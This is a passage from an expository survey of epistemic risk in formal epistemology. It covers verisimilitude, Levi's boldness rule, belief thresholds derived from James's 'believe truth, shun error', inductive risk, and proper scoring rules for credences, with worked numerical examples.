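Popper also had to explain how science could make progress if its theories kept turning out to be false. Newton's mechanics is false, but it seems closer to the truth than the theories it replaced. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he tried to define what "closer" means by comparing what theories imply. Theory *B* is closer to the truth than theory *A* if

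- every true consequence of *A* is also a consequence of *B*,
- every false consequence of *B* is also a consequence of *A*, and
- either *B* has a true consequence that *A* lacks, or *A* has a false consequence that *B* lacks.

This ranking does not reward empty or contradictory theories. A tautology has no false consequences, but any true theory with some content ranks above it. A contradiction implies every truth, but also every falsehood, so it does not rank above anything.

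In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition cannot do what Popper wanted. Suppose that *B* is false and closer to the truth than *A*. Because *B* is false, it has a false consequence *f*, and by the second condition *A* implies *f* too. The third condition leaves two possibilities.

Suppose first that *B* implies a truth *t* that *A* does not. Then *B* also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. By the second condition, *A* implies it as well. But anything that implies "*t* and *f*" implies *t*, so *A* implies *t*, which is a contradiction.

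Now suppose that *A* implies a falsehood *g* that *B* does not. Then *A* also implies "if *f*, then *g*". Logicians count such a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, so this is a true consequence of *A*, and by the first condition *B* implies it. But *B* also implies *f*, so *B* implies *g*, which is again a contradiction.

Neither possibility can occur, so no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. For example, the Solar System has eight planets, and Mars has two moons. If someone who thinks that there are seven planets adds to her theory that Mars has two moons, the theory gains a truth, but it also gains the falsehood "there are seven planets and Mars has two moons". Adding a new truth to a false theory always adds new falsehoods too. The definition can still rank true theories by how much they imply, but Popper needed it to compare false ones.

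Tichý suggested counting how many basic features of the world a theory gets wrong. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Someone who says it is cold, rainy and windy makes one mistake, and someone who says it is cold, dry and still makes three. Miller replied that the count depends on the choice of features. Call weather *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, "cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", which has one mistake, and "cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which has three.

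Treanor's idea of resemblance has the same difficulty, since it requires some features to matter more than others. It is easy to say that "rainy" describes a more natural feature than "Minnesotan", but harder to say which features are natural when two physical theories describe the world in quite different terms.

### Hempel's and Levi's ways of combining truth and content

A different approach gives credit for both truth and content. In 1960 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel proposed that accepting a true hypothesis is worth as much as its content, accepting a false one costs the same amount, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. If a hypothesis has probability *p* and content *c*, the expected value of accepting it is

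*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(2*p* − 1).

A tautology has no content, so accepting it gains nothing. A contradiction has a content of 1 and no chance of being true, so accepting it has an expected value of −1. Between these extremes, accepting a hypothesis is better than suspending judgement only if its probability is above one half. The archivist would therefore conclude that Anna wrote the letter.

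Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, points out a limitation of this early theory, which Levi also developed independently. An inquirer could only accept one of the rival hypotheses or suspend judgement completely. If the probabilities had been 0.45 for Anna, 0.45 for Bruno and 0.1 for Clara, the archivist would have had to suspend judgement about all three, despite having good evidence against Clara.

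Levi's later theory allows answers such as "Anna or Bruno". He began this programme in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), and Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, finds that most of the later changes were to details. In the 2005 version, an answer *A* has a probability *Q*(*A*) of being true and an informational value of 1 − *M*(*A*). *M* follows the rules of probability, but it measures how uninformative an answer is to the inquirer, not how likely it is. If she finds the three names equally informative, each has an *M* of 1/3, "Anna or Bruno" has 2/3, and the answer that includes all three has 1.

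The inquirer gives a weight α to truth and 1 − α to informational value. The expected value of accepting *A* is then

α*Q*(*A*) + (1 − α)(1 − *M*(*A*)).

Subtracting the constant 1 − α and dividing by α does not change which answer comes out best, and it leaves

*Q*(*A*) − *qM*(*A*), where *q* = (1 − α)/α.

Levi calls *q* the inquirer's boldness. He requires α to be at least one half so that no false answer is worth more than a true one, and this keeps *q* between 0 and 1. Both *Q* and *M* add up over the hypotheses in an answer, so the inquirer can consider each hypothesis by itself. Keeping a hypothesis raises the total if *Q* > *qM* and lowers it if *Q* < *qM*. Levi's rule is therefore to reject a hypothesis if and only if *Q* < *qM*, and to believe that one of the remaining hypotheses is true.

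For the letter, this means rejecting anyone whose probability is below *q*/3. At *q* = 1 the cut-off is 0.33, and only Anna survives. At *q* = 0.5 it is 0.17, so the archivist rejects Clara and suspends judgement between Anna and Bruno. At *q* = 0.2 it is 0.07, and she keeps all three, which is complete suspension. The expected values agree:

| Answer | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
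| Anna | **0.27** | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Anna or Bruno | 0.23 | **0.57** | 0.77 |
| Anna, Bruno or Clara | 0 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| A contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contradiction is never the best option, because it would do better than complete suspension only if *q* were above 1. At *q* = 0, where information counts for nothing, an inquirer never goes beyond what she already believes, and Olsson calls her an inductive sceptic. At any higher value, strong enough evidence will lead her to an informative belief. Olsson gives an example in which a liquid will turn red with probability 0.9, white with probability 0.09 or blue with probability 0.01. An inquirer with *q* = 0.2, who could not rule out any of the letter's possible authors, can rule out blue. With *q* = 0.3 she also rules out white and predicts red.

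The rule works only because *M* is separate from *Q*. If the archivist measured content as described earlier, as 1 minus the probability that an answer is true, *M* would equal *Q* and the expected value of any answer would be (1 − *q*)*Q*(*A*). For any *q* below 1, this is greatest when *Q* is 1, so the best answer would again be the one that rules nothing out, even though content has some weight. Levi says that *M* need not match the inquirer's degrees of belief, and that Popper's view differed on this point.

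Levi gives the inquirer a good deal of freedom in setting *M*, which can reflect simplicity, explanatory power or even how well a hypothesis suits a political agenda. Suppose the archivist would find it much more illuminating if Clara wrote the letter, so she gives Clara an *M* of 0.08 and the other two 0.46 each. At *q* = 1 she rejects Bruno, because 0.3 is below 0.46, and keeps Clara, because 0.1 is above 0.08. She then believes that Anna or Clara wrote the letter, although Bruno is three times as likely as Clara. Levi could say that she is entitled to take a greater risk for a more valuable answer. But her firm belief that Bruno didn't write the letter then depends heavily on what she hoped to find.

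The result can also depend on how she words the question, even if her evidence and boldness stay the same. With *q* = 0.85 and three equally informative names, the cut-off is 0.28, so she cannot choose between Anna and Bruno. If she asks only whether Anna wrote the letter, and treats "yes" and "no" as equally informative, the cut-off is 0.425. "No" has a probability of 0.4, so she rejects it and believes that Anna wrote the letter.

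Olsson raises a related doubt about whether "Anna or Bruno" is an answer. Someone who asks who wrote a letter wants a name and would keep looking after hearing it. Levi replies that anyone who insists on a definite answer must show why partial suspension serves the inquiry less well. Olsson accepts this as a reason for letting inquirers believe "Anna or Bruno", but he does not think believing it answers their question.

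## Weighing true beliefs against false ones

Levi's rule weighs truth against information. A simpler rule ignores content and weighs true beliefs against false ones, as James's two laws suggest. Suppose that each true belief is worth *R* to a person (for being right) and each false belief costs her *W* (for being wrong), while suspending judgement is worth nothing. If her credence in a claim is *r*, believing it has a chance *r* of gaining her *R* and a chance 1 − *r* of costing her *W*. Its expected value is therefore

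*rR* − (1 − *r*)*W* = *r*(*R* + *W*) − *W*.

Believing is better than suspending judgement when this is above zero, which means when

*r* > *W*/(*R* + *W*).

The quantity on the right is the *belief threshold*. Pettigrew (2021) derives it in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* to make James's view precise. He takes the scheme from Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst, who followed a suggestion of Hempel's. When *R* and *W* are equal, the threshold is one half, as it was in Hempel's early theory.

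The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *R*, so doubling both does not change it. The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. Someone who refuses to believe anything with a probability below 0.95 treats a false belief as 19 times as bad as a true one is good, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. With a threshold of 0.99, the ratio is 99.

### Six claims and four weightings

Suppose a person is considering six independent claims, and her credences in them are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Let *R* be 1. What she should believe then depends on *W*:

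| *W* | Threshold | Claims believed | Expected true | Expected false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6 | 4.94 | 1.06 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.64 | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| 199 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *W* = 3 she stops after the fourth claim because the fifth has a 0.7 chance of adding 1 to her total and a 0.3 chance of subtracting 3, an expected loss of 0.2. At *W* = 1 she believes all six, although the chance that at least one is false is about 72 per cent. Someone whose only goal was to have no false beliefs would find that alarming, but she accepts the likely error because she expects nearly five true beliefs.

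At *W* = 199 the null option is again the best, since even the claim at 0.99 has an expected value of −1. But new evidence could change this result, which it couldn't when only errors counted. If she came across a seventh claim with a credence of 0.999, she would believe it. Whether believing nothing is a trivial solution for her depends on how the 199 was chosen. If a false belief really is that bad for her, believing nothing is the right response to the evidence she has.

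Setting either value to zero brings back one of the two trivial solutions. If *R* = 0, the threshold is *W*/*W* = 1, so she should suspend judgement if she has any doubt. Even if she is certain, believing is only as good as suspending, since a true belief gains her nothing. If *W* = 0, the threshold is 0, so believing is better than suspending for any claim that has some chance of being true. She would then believe all six claims and their negations. Exactly one of each pair is true, so six of her twelve beliefs would be true and six false.

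The threshold does not rule out every trivial solution in between. For most of *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) assumes that a true belief is worth the same whatever it is about. A person can then raise her score as far as she likes by Kitcher's method of adding "or Napoleon was Dutch" and similar endings to something she is already sure of. Weighing truths against errors gives people a reason to hold beliefs, but not a reason to hold informative ones.

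### Contradictory beliefs

When *R* is larger than *W*, the threshold falls below one half, with the odd result that believing both a claim and its negation can have a higher expected value than believing only one of them. If *R* = 3 and *W* = 1, the threshold is 0.25. A person whose credence in a claim is 0.6 has a credence of 0.4 in its negation, so both are above the threshold. Believing both gains her 3 − 1 = 2 for certain, while believing only the claim has an expected value of 1.4.

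Pettigrew's version avoids this recommendation by counting disbelief as a separate attitude, worth *R* if the claim is false and −*W* if it is true. The person can now believe the claim and disbelieve its negation, which has an expected value of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, higher than that of believing both. Believing a claim is at least as good as disbelieving it only when its probability is at least one half. So when *R* is at least as large as *W*, the threshold for belief stays at one half, however large *R* is. When *W* is larger than *R*, she suspends judgement if the probability is between *R*/(*R* + *W*) and *W*/(*R* + *W*), believes if it is above that range and disbelieves if it is below.

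In his 2016 article *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, Pettigrew also asked what James's two laws imply without the probabilities used in these results. One option *dominates* another if it is better in every possible situation. Suppose someone believes both a claim and its negation. Exactly one of these beliefs is true, so she scores *R* − *W* in every situation. If *W* is greater than *R*, this is a certain loss, and suspending judgement on both claims dominates believing both. If *R* is at least as large as *W*, nothing dominates believing both. Believing the claim and disbelieving its negation scores 2*R* if the claim is true but −2*W* if it is false, so it is not better in both situations.

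When *R* is strictly greater than *W*, believing the contradictory pair even dominates suspending judgement on both. (Pettigrew says in a draft that suspending also loses when *R* and *W* are equal, but then both options score zero.) Dominance alone therefore can't rule out contradictory beliefs for people who care more about truth than error, but that doesn't mean they should hold them. They have to use their evidence as well. If the evidence favours one side even slightly, believing that side and disbelieving the other has a higher expected value than believing both.

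Pettigrew has a related doubt about whether *R* and *W* may be equal. If they are, a person whose evidence makes a claim exactly as likely as not may believe both the claim and its negation, which he says seems wrong. For example, she could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it won't. The problem goes away if a false belief is even slightly worse than a true belief is good.

Requiring *W* to exceed *R* prevents contradictory pairs but not inconsistencies among larger sets of beliefs. Easwaran's Dr Truthlove, who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods, has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it. Since every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, she also believes that hers contains at least one, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Suppose the book has 200 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. The chance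 that at least one is false is about 87 per cent. With *R* = 1 and *W* = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so she should believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false. This guarantees her a false belief, but giving up her belief in all the book's claims to avoid it would be far worse. Easwaran thinks she can defend her beliefs in roughly this way.

### Looking only at the best and worst cases

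A person's attitude to risk can affect her choice of decision rule as well as the values she gives to outcomes. James speaks of the "risk of losing the truth", which Pettigrew interprets in a draft using the Hurwicz criterion, a rule for choosing between options without probabilities. The rule gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the value of an option's best possible outcome and 1 − λ to the value of its worst. The person picks the option with the highest weighted total.

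For example, suppose that carrying an umbrella causes someone 10 units of discomfort if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, while going without causes 12 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives weight λ to dry weather and 1 − λ to rain, the weighted discomfort is 10 − 4λ for carrying the umbrella and 12 − 12λ for leaving it at home. She should therefore carry it if λ is below 1/4, which means giving rain more than 3/4 of the weight. Pettigrew takes λ to express the weight a believer gives to "Believe truth!" and 1 − λ the weight she gives to "Shun error!"

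His main example has you choose a number from 1 to 9 while somebody else considers nine claims, one for each number. She knows that exactly one of them is true but has no idea which. Let *R* = 1 and *W* = 3. Three of her options matter:

| Attitude to the nine claims | Best score | Worst score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelieve all nine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspend on one, disbelieve eight | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4λ |
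| Believe one, disbelieve eight | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8λ |

If she disbelieves all nine, she is right eight times and wrong once, so she always scores 8 − 3 = 5. If she believes that you chose 7 and disbelieves the rest, she scores 9 if you did. If you didn't, she has one false belief, one mistaken disbelief and seven correct ones, and scores 1. The last column shows that she should disbelieve all nine when λ is below 1/4, suspend judgement on one when λ is between 1/4 and 3/4, and believe one when λ is above 3/4. At exactly 1/4 or 3/4, the neighbouring options tie.

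The most cautious person in this example disbelieves all nine, which guarantees her a score of 5 even though she knows that one of those disbeliefs is mistaken. The null option, suspending judgement on all nine, would score 0. If *W* were above 8, disbelieving all nine would certainly lose points, and a person who looked only at the worst case would suspend judgement about everything. A cautious decision rule therefore leads to believing and disbelieving nothing only when the penalty for errors is also large.

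At the other end, a person with λ above 3/4 believes that you chose 7, or any other number she likes, with no evidence in its favour. Pettigrew thought this vindicated James against Clifford, because it can then be rational to pick one of several hypotheses that the evidence does not distinguish. Horowitz, commenting on the draft, saw it as a reason to reject the rule, because a rational person would not choose a hypothesis arbitrarily. Pettigrew replied that he found this intuition appealing, but that James had explained it as an aversion to epistemic risk. On this account, Clifford's attitude is at the cautious end of a range, and he has not shown why everyone should share it.

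Horowitz's objection is stronger when people know the probabilities. The Hurwicz criterion uses only the best and worst outcomes, so it gives the same answer for a fair draw with nine numbered balls. Someone following the rule who knew that each ball had a one in nine chance would still believe that number 7 was coming up if her λ was high enough, even though this belief would have an expected value of about −2.6. The rule is easier to defend for someone who has no probabilities, and in his 2021 book Pettigrew uses a generalised version only to choose the credences people have before they get any evidence.

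### Who sets the ratio

If the threshold depends on *R* and *W*, evidence alone does not determine what a person should believe. Pettigrew attributes this argument to the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who used it to defend *permissivism*, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally hold different attitudes. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball at random from an urn containing seven purple balls and three green ones. Everybody who knows this should agree that the probability of purple is 0.7. With *R* = 1, a person whose *W* is 2 has a threshold of 0.67 and should believe that the ball will be purple. If her *W* is 3, the threshold is 0.75 and she should suspend judgement, even though the evidence and the probability are the same.

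Easwaran reads James as treating the two values as features of a person's "passional nature". Riggs (2008), in *Epistemic Risk and Relativism*, argues that it is not obvious that one weighting is objectively correct for everyone in all circumstances. He holds that in some circumstances a range of weightings are equally rational. In his example of two widget inspectors, which one did better depends on the weighting. Since one in ten of Ms Careless's widgets was defective, she did better than Mr Nervous unless a defective widget costs the company about nine times what a working one earns.

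One worry is that this makes rational belief relative to taste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains that relativists about a subject hold that the truth about it varies with something else. A cultural relativist about justification, for example, thinks that what people may justifiably believe varies with local norms. If it varies instead with how much each person minds being wrong, a man who believes a conspiracy theory might defend his belief by saying that error doesn't bother him.

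Riggs does not have to accept that defence. He claims that a range of weightings can be rational in some circumstances, but he can still rule out others. He also thinks that people can be wrong about their own values and how strongly they hold them, so someone who says he doesn't mind error may be mistaken. In Pettigrew's version, the weights determine how probable a claim must be before it is rational to believe it, but they don't change the claim's probability. Because that threshold never falls below one half, even a conspiracy theorist who didn't mind error at all could not rationally believe in a conspiracy that his evidence made unlikely.

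There is no similar limit on caution. A person who makes *W* large enough can put the threshold above any probability short of 1, and so defend suspending judgement about almost anything, including well-established science. Permissivists therefore need some limit on the ratio to criticise a person who believes almost nothing. Pettigrew says we might allow *W* = 3 with *R* = 2 and reject *W* = 1,000 with *R* = 1, but he does not say where the line falls. He notes that James's remark about people with a horror of being duped may suggest such a limit, though James may not have meant to call them irrational. The two laws amount only to the claims that truth is good and error is bad, so it is hard to see how they could set a limit by themselves.

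### When mistakes have practical costs

One way to set the ratio is by the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a chemist tests a batch of baby food for lead and finds that it is 95 per cent likely to be clean. A correct conclusion scores 1 either way. If wrongly calling the food clean scores −99, she needs a probability of at least 0.99 before she concludes that it is clean. If wrongly calling it contaminated scores only −3, she can conclude that it is contaminated once the probability that it is clean falls to 0.25. At 0.95, she should therefore draw neither conclusion. But if the batch were paint for a theatre set, and wrongly calling it clean scored only −3, the threshold would be 0.75 and the same result would be enough to conclude that it is clean.

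Philosophers of science call this the argument from *inductive risk*, after Hempel. Richard Rudner stated it famously, and Heather Douglas revived it in recent debate. P. D. Magnus also finds it in James. His *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism* (2020) distinguishes it from James's argument about beliefs that help to make themselves true, such as a climber's confidence that he can make a leap. Few beliefs are of that kind, but the argument from risk covers almost all beliefs, because conclusions about the world nearly always go beyond the evidence and could be wrong. In a blog post, *Papers on the JRD thesis*, Magnus names the resulting view after James, Rudner and Douglas. It holds that whenever scientists announce a judgement of fact, they trade one risk of error against another, and that the right balance depends on how bad each error would be.

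The argument does not allow people to believe whatever they want to be true. Magnus adopts Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. The value of an outcome plays a direct role if a person believes the food is clean because it would be good for it to be clean. It plays an indirect role if she considers what she would gain or lose by believing this, both if it is true and if it is false. Only the indirect role is legitimate, except where believing something helps to bring it about. Clifford's shipowner went wrong by giving his wish for a sound ship a direct role. If he had considered what would happen to the emigrants if he were mistaken, he would have demanded much better evidence.

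Practical costs can also lower the threshold. The formula assumes that suspending judgement costs nothing, but a patient may get worse while a doctor waits to decide what is wrong. If suspending costs *S*, believing is better when

*r* > (*W* − *S*)/(*R* + *W*).

With *R* = 1 and *W* = 3, a penalty of 1 for suspending judgment lowers the threshold for belief from 0.75 to 0.5. A high enough penalty removes the advantage of waiting, and James thought judges were in this position.

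Freedman (2013) argues in *Interests, Disagreement and Epistemic Risk* that to tell whether someone is justified in believing a claim, we must assess her evidence in proportion to her practical interest in the claim. On a view like this, two people who agree about the evidence may still disagree about whether it justifies belief, because more depends on the answer for one of them.

### The evidentialist reply

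Evidentialists can reply that the practical consequences of being wrong are reasons for acting, not for believing. The chemist should keep the baby food off the shelves because a 5 per cent chance of lead is too high, but how much risk is acceptable has nothing to do with whether the evidence supports the claim that the food is clean. Clifford could easily give this reply, since he already held that people must often act on probabilities before they have a right to believe.

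Magnus has two answers. He says that Clifford would not accept such a sharp separation, because Clifford's own argument relies on the harm that credulity does to society. He also says that believing truth and shunning error are both epistemic duties, so balancing them is an epistemic matter even when the balance depends on temperament. The second answer shows that evidence alone does not fix the threshold, but it does not show that lead poisoning should help fix it. An evidentialist could agree that people need some ratio of *W* to *R* but insist that it reflect only how much they care about believing truth and avoiding error for their own sake.

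Magnus also relies on a medical case from the philosopher Alexander Klein. In the early 1980s most doctors thought that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and his collaborators had found that patients with ulcers tended to have the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, but the bacterium might merely have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Attempts to infect piglets had no effect. Marshall swallowed a vial of the bacteria and became ill, and biopsies confirmed that the bacterium causes disease. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Magnus concludes that Marshall believed his hypothesis before he had sufficient evidence, and that a theory of rational belief should not condemn him for it.

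Perhaps Marshall only thought the hypothesis was promising enough to test. His research funding was running out, so he had more to gain from a risky experiment than his colleagues did. Magnus answers that Marshall was willing to recommend treating patients on the basis of his hypothesis even before the experiment, and that he and his colleagues had the same stake in the patients' health. But Marshall could have recommended the treatment without believing it would work. If antibiotics were fairly safe and the existing treatments poor, a moderate chance of a cure could have been enough reason to try them. Even if Marshall did believe the hypothesis, the fact that it turned out to be true does not show that he was entitled to believe it. Clifford condemned the shipowner in the version where the ship arrived safely. He would probably have approved of Marshall's experiment, though, because Marshall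 tested his idea instead of stifling his doubts.

Marshall's case is more useful against another evidentialist argument. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, who defend Clifford, compare believing on weak evidence to breaking a diet "just this once", which weakens the habit of resisting. Magnus replies that one lapse need not lead to more, and that Marshall's colleagues did not become credulous by tolerating his belief. They received his proposals coolly and did not let him give ulcer patients antibiotics until he had published better evidence.

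If practical stakes set the threshold for belief, and the food company and the theatre sent the chemist samples of the same material with the same test results, she would, awkwardly, have to believe that one was clean and suspend judgement about the other. An evidentialist would say that she should report a probability of 0.95 and let each customer decide what to do. She would then not have to choose a threshold for them, but she would still need one for accepting the assumptions behind the 0.95, such as that her instrument was working and that nobody had mixed up the samples. How carefully she should check those assumptions depends partly on who is going to eat the food.

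## Degrees of belief, and which questions to have an opinion on

A chemist who reports a probability of 0.95 need not choose between believing a claim and suspending judgement. But anyone who later evaluates her reports must decide what counts as a fault in a probability, and if they count only one kind of fault, trivial solutions become possible again.

Let *x* be her credence in a claim and *p* the probability of the claim on her evidence. Suppose she pays a penalty of *x*² if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. Her expected penalty is

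(1 − *p*)*x*².

This is zero at *x* = 0 and, unless *p* = 1, positive at every other credence. She therefore does best with a credence of 0, however good her evidence for the claim, and the same reasoning gives her a credence of 0 in its negation. She would then be certain that it won't rain tomorrow and also certain that it will, which is different from having no opinion. One of these certainties is completely wrong, but she isn't penalized for it, because she has no credence in any falsehood.

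Now suppose her penalty is (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and zero if it is false. Her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *x*)², which is smallest at *x* = 1 for any claim that has some chance of being true. She should then have full credence in every such claim, and usually in its negation too.

The *quadratic score*, also called the Brier score, adds the two penalties together. Its expected value is

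*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her credence affects only the term (*x* − *p*)², which is smallest when *x* = *p*. She does best by matching her credence to the evidence. For a claim with a probability of 0.7, the expected penalties are:

| Penalty for | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.7 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in falsehoods only | **0** | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.30 |
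| Missing truths only | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.063 | **0** |
| Both (quadratic score) | 0.70 | 0.25 | **0.21** | 0.30 |

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is one on which you get the best expected score only by reporting your actual credence. The quadratic score is strictly proper, but not every score that counts both faults is. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, someone with credence *p* = 0.7 who reported *x* would have an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*x*, so she would do best by claiming certainty. Horowitz reports an objection to this score from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, that someone who used it to set her credences should take a guess and stick with it, even if she knew she would learn more within the hour.

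### Different weights, same credence

One might expect people who fear error to have more cautious credences. Horowitz adapts an example from Thomas Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election and agree that it favours the Democrat. The one who cares more about believing truth has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, and the one who cares more about avoiding error has a credence of 0.6. If both are rational, the same evidence can support different credences depending on how people weigh James's two laws, much as two people in a diner can rationally order different snacks because their tastes differ.

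One way to give error more weight is to triple the quadratic score's penalty for credence in falsehoods. If a person's credence in a claim is 0.7, the credence with the best expected score is then about 0.44. But this score is not strictly proper. Once she lowers her credence to 0.44, the same calculation gives 0.21, and then 0.08, although she has learned nothing new. The first step also lowers her credence in the claim's negation from 0.3 to 0.125, so her two credences no longer add up to 1.

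A strictly proper score can treat error as worse without this result. Suppose the penalty is 2*x*³ if the claim is false and 1 − 3*x*² + 2*x*³ if it is true. Being certain of a falsehood costs 2, while being certain that a truth is false costs only 1. The expected penalty is

*p* − 3*px*² + 2*x*³,

which falls as *x* rises towards *p* and increases after that. With a probability of 0.7, the best credence is 0.7 again. The extra weight on error changes how bad the other credences are, but not which one is best.

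Horowitz extends the point to learning. Before the polls come out, each person already has a credence that the Democrat will win given particular poll results. Under any strictly proper score, the best plan is to adopt that credence if those results come in, which philosophers call *conditionalization*. If the two people exchanged scores, neither would have a reason to change credence. They can end up at 0.7 and 0.6 only if they started with different credences, perhaps because one thought that poll leads tend to last and the other thought that a lot could change in six months. Unlike the diners, neither can excuse the other by pointing to different goals, because each regards her own credence as the best one by both scores.

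A follower of James could reply by allowing scores that are not strictly proper. Horowitz defends requiring strictly proper scores with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. If a consumer magazine recommends one toaster, but also recommends a rival magazine that prefers a different toaster as the best source of advice, nobody can follow its advice consistently. Similarly, she thinks it incoherent to have a credence of 0.7 while regarding 0.9 as more accurate. She also considers letting people work out what credence the evidence supports, say 0.65, and then adjust it up or down to suit their attitude to error. That would explain the election case, but she thinks it sounds like going beyond the evidence, which many permissivists would not want to allow.

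The choice of score does matter in some unusual cases. In one that Horowitz takes from Sarah Moss, an evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose. The quadratic score gives both the same expected penalty, 0.22. The score that treats certainty in a falsehood as twice as bad gives expected penalties of 0.376 for 0.6 and 0.380 for 0.8, so someone who used it would choose 0.6. Horowitz replies that neither credence is fully rational for you, and that the two people in the election case aren't limited to a short list of credences.

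Horowitz's argument shows that James's laws do not explain why people could rationally start with different credences. It does not prove that each body of evidence supports only one credence, since people might rationally differ for some other reason. Someone who weighs error more heavily may still suspend judgement where a bolder person believes, as with the belief threshold, but that weighting is no reason to change the credence itself. Horowitz suggests that the two goals may also matter when people decide whether and how to gather evidence.

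### Attitudes to risk in the starting credences

Pettigrew agrees that attitudes to risk cannot enter through the score. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, he puts them into the rule by which people choose their starting credences, the ones they have before they get any evidence. He does this because calculating an expected score requires probabilities, and people have none yet at that stage.

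Where the Hurwicz criterion uses only the best and worst outcomes, his *generalised Hurwicz criterion* ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst, multiplies each by a weight for its place in the ranking, and adds the results. Pettigrew's book describes his six-year-old godson, who knows the names of three candidates for president (Joe, Donald and Jo) and almost nothing else about the election. Suppose the boy adds up quadratic penalties for his credences in the three possible results. With two sets of weights, one favouring the best outcome and one the worst, his penalties would be:

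| Starting credences | Best, middle and worst penalty | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.67** |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38, 0.78, 0.98 | **0.62** | 0.80 |

The cautious weights, on the right, make equal credences the best possible choice. The bold weights make 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the best, but these can be assigned to the candidates in any order, so the boy has six equally good options. Any starting credences are permissible for someone with suitable weights. In Pettigrew's account, people then conditionalize on their evidence and stop giving extra weight to good or bad outcomes. Different starting credences usually lead to different later ones, so two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree because they began with different attitudes to risk.

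Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects that cautious people could not learn from experience. If you see seventeen birds on an island and all of them are green, you should be fairly confident that the next will be green too. But suppose that birds come in five colours and that you began with equal credence in every possible sequence of eighteen birds. Five sequences begin with seventeen green birds, one for each colour of the last bird, so your credence that the next bird will be green is still one in five, as it was before you saw any. A cautious person's opinions about the unseen birds are therefore as uninformative as having no opinions about them.

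Bold people fare no better on this account. It allows them credences that let them learn, but it equally allows credences on which seeing seventeen green birds makes it very likely that the eighteenth will be blue. Schwarz blames the assumption that an option is just as good if its outcomes are swapped between possibilities. This assumption gives possibilities in which our senses systematically deceive us the same importance as those in which our senses work. Schwarz thinks rational people should give the deceptive possibilities less importance, even before they have evidence against them.

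Pettigrew considers requiring starting credences to match objective chances where the hypotheses specify them. Someone could then learn about an urn's contents by drawing balls from it, if she knew that the draws were independent. Schwarz replies that people learn in many situations that have no well-defined chances. According to Babic's 2025 review of Pettigrew's book, Pettigrew concedes that some permissible starting credences are poor for learning, but stresses that rationality does not require anyone to have them. This defence is weak because the rule allows cautious people only equal credences, even though rationality may not require them to be cautious.

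Babic objects instead that a rule for selecting credences seems to assume that people can choose what to believe. Pettigrew describes the choice as hypothetical. He asks what it would be rational to choose if you could pick your beliefs and cared only about their epistemic value. Babic would rather use epistemic risk to describe credences than to select them. Under the quadratic score, a credence of 0.9 is risky because the penalty is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 carries no such risk because the penalty is 0.25 either way. Describing credences by their risk keeps part of James's contrast between bold and cautious believers, and Horowitz's argument does not undermine it. But such a description doesn't show that both kinds of believer are rational.

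### Having no credences at all

All these comparisons assume a fixed list of claims. Given such a list, a strictly proper score removes the incentive to answer 0 or 1 to everything. But people have no credence in many claims because they have never considered them, and some claims they could not consider at all. Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, mentions Mary, an imaginary scientist who has never seen red. Until she sees it, she cannot entertain some possibilities about what seeing red is like.

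Accuracy theorists usually add up the penalties for all of a person's credences. No penalty is below zero, so if people can differ in which claims they have credences in, a person with no credences gets the perfect total of zero. Even someone whose credences match her evidence exactly has an expected quadratic penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) for each credence *p*, which is above zero unless she is certain. Carr concludes that on this measure people should have credences only in claims they can be certain about, such as tautologies and contradictions. Having no credences gets a perfect total even under a strictly proper score, which prevents a person from improving her expected result by misreporting a credence she has.

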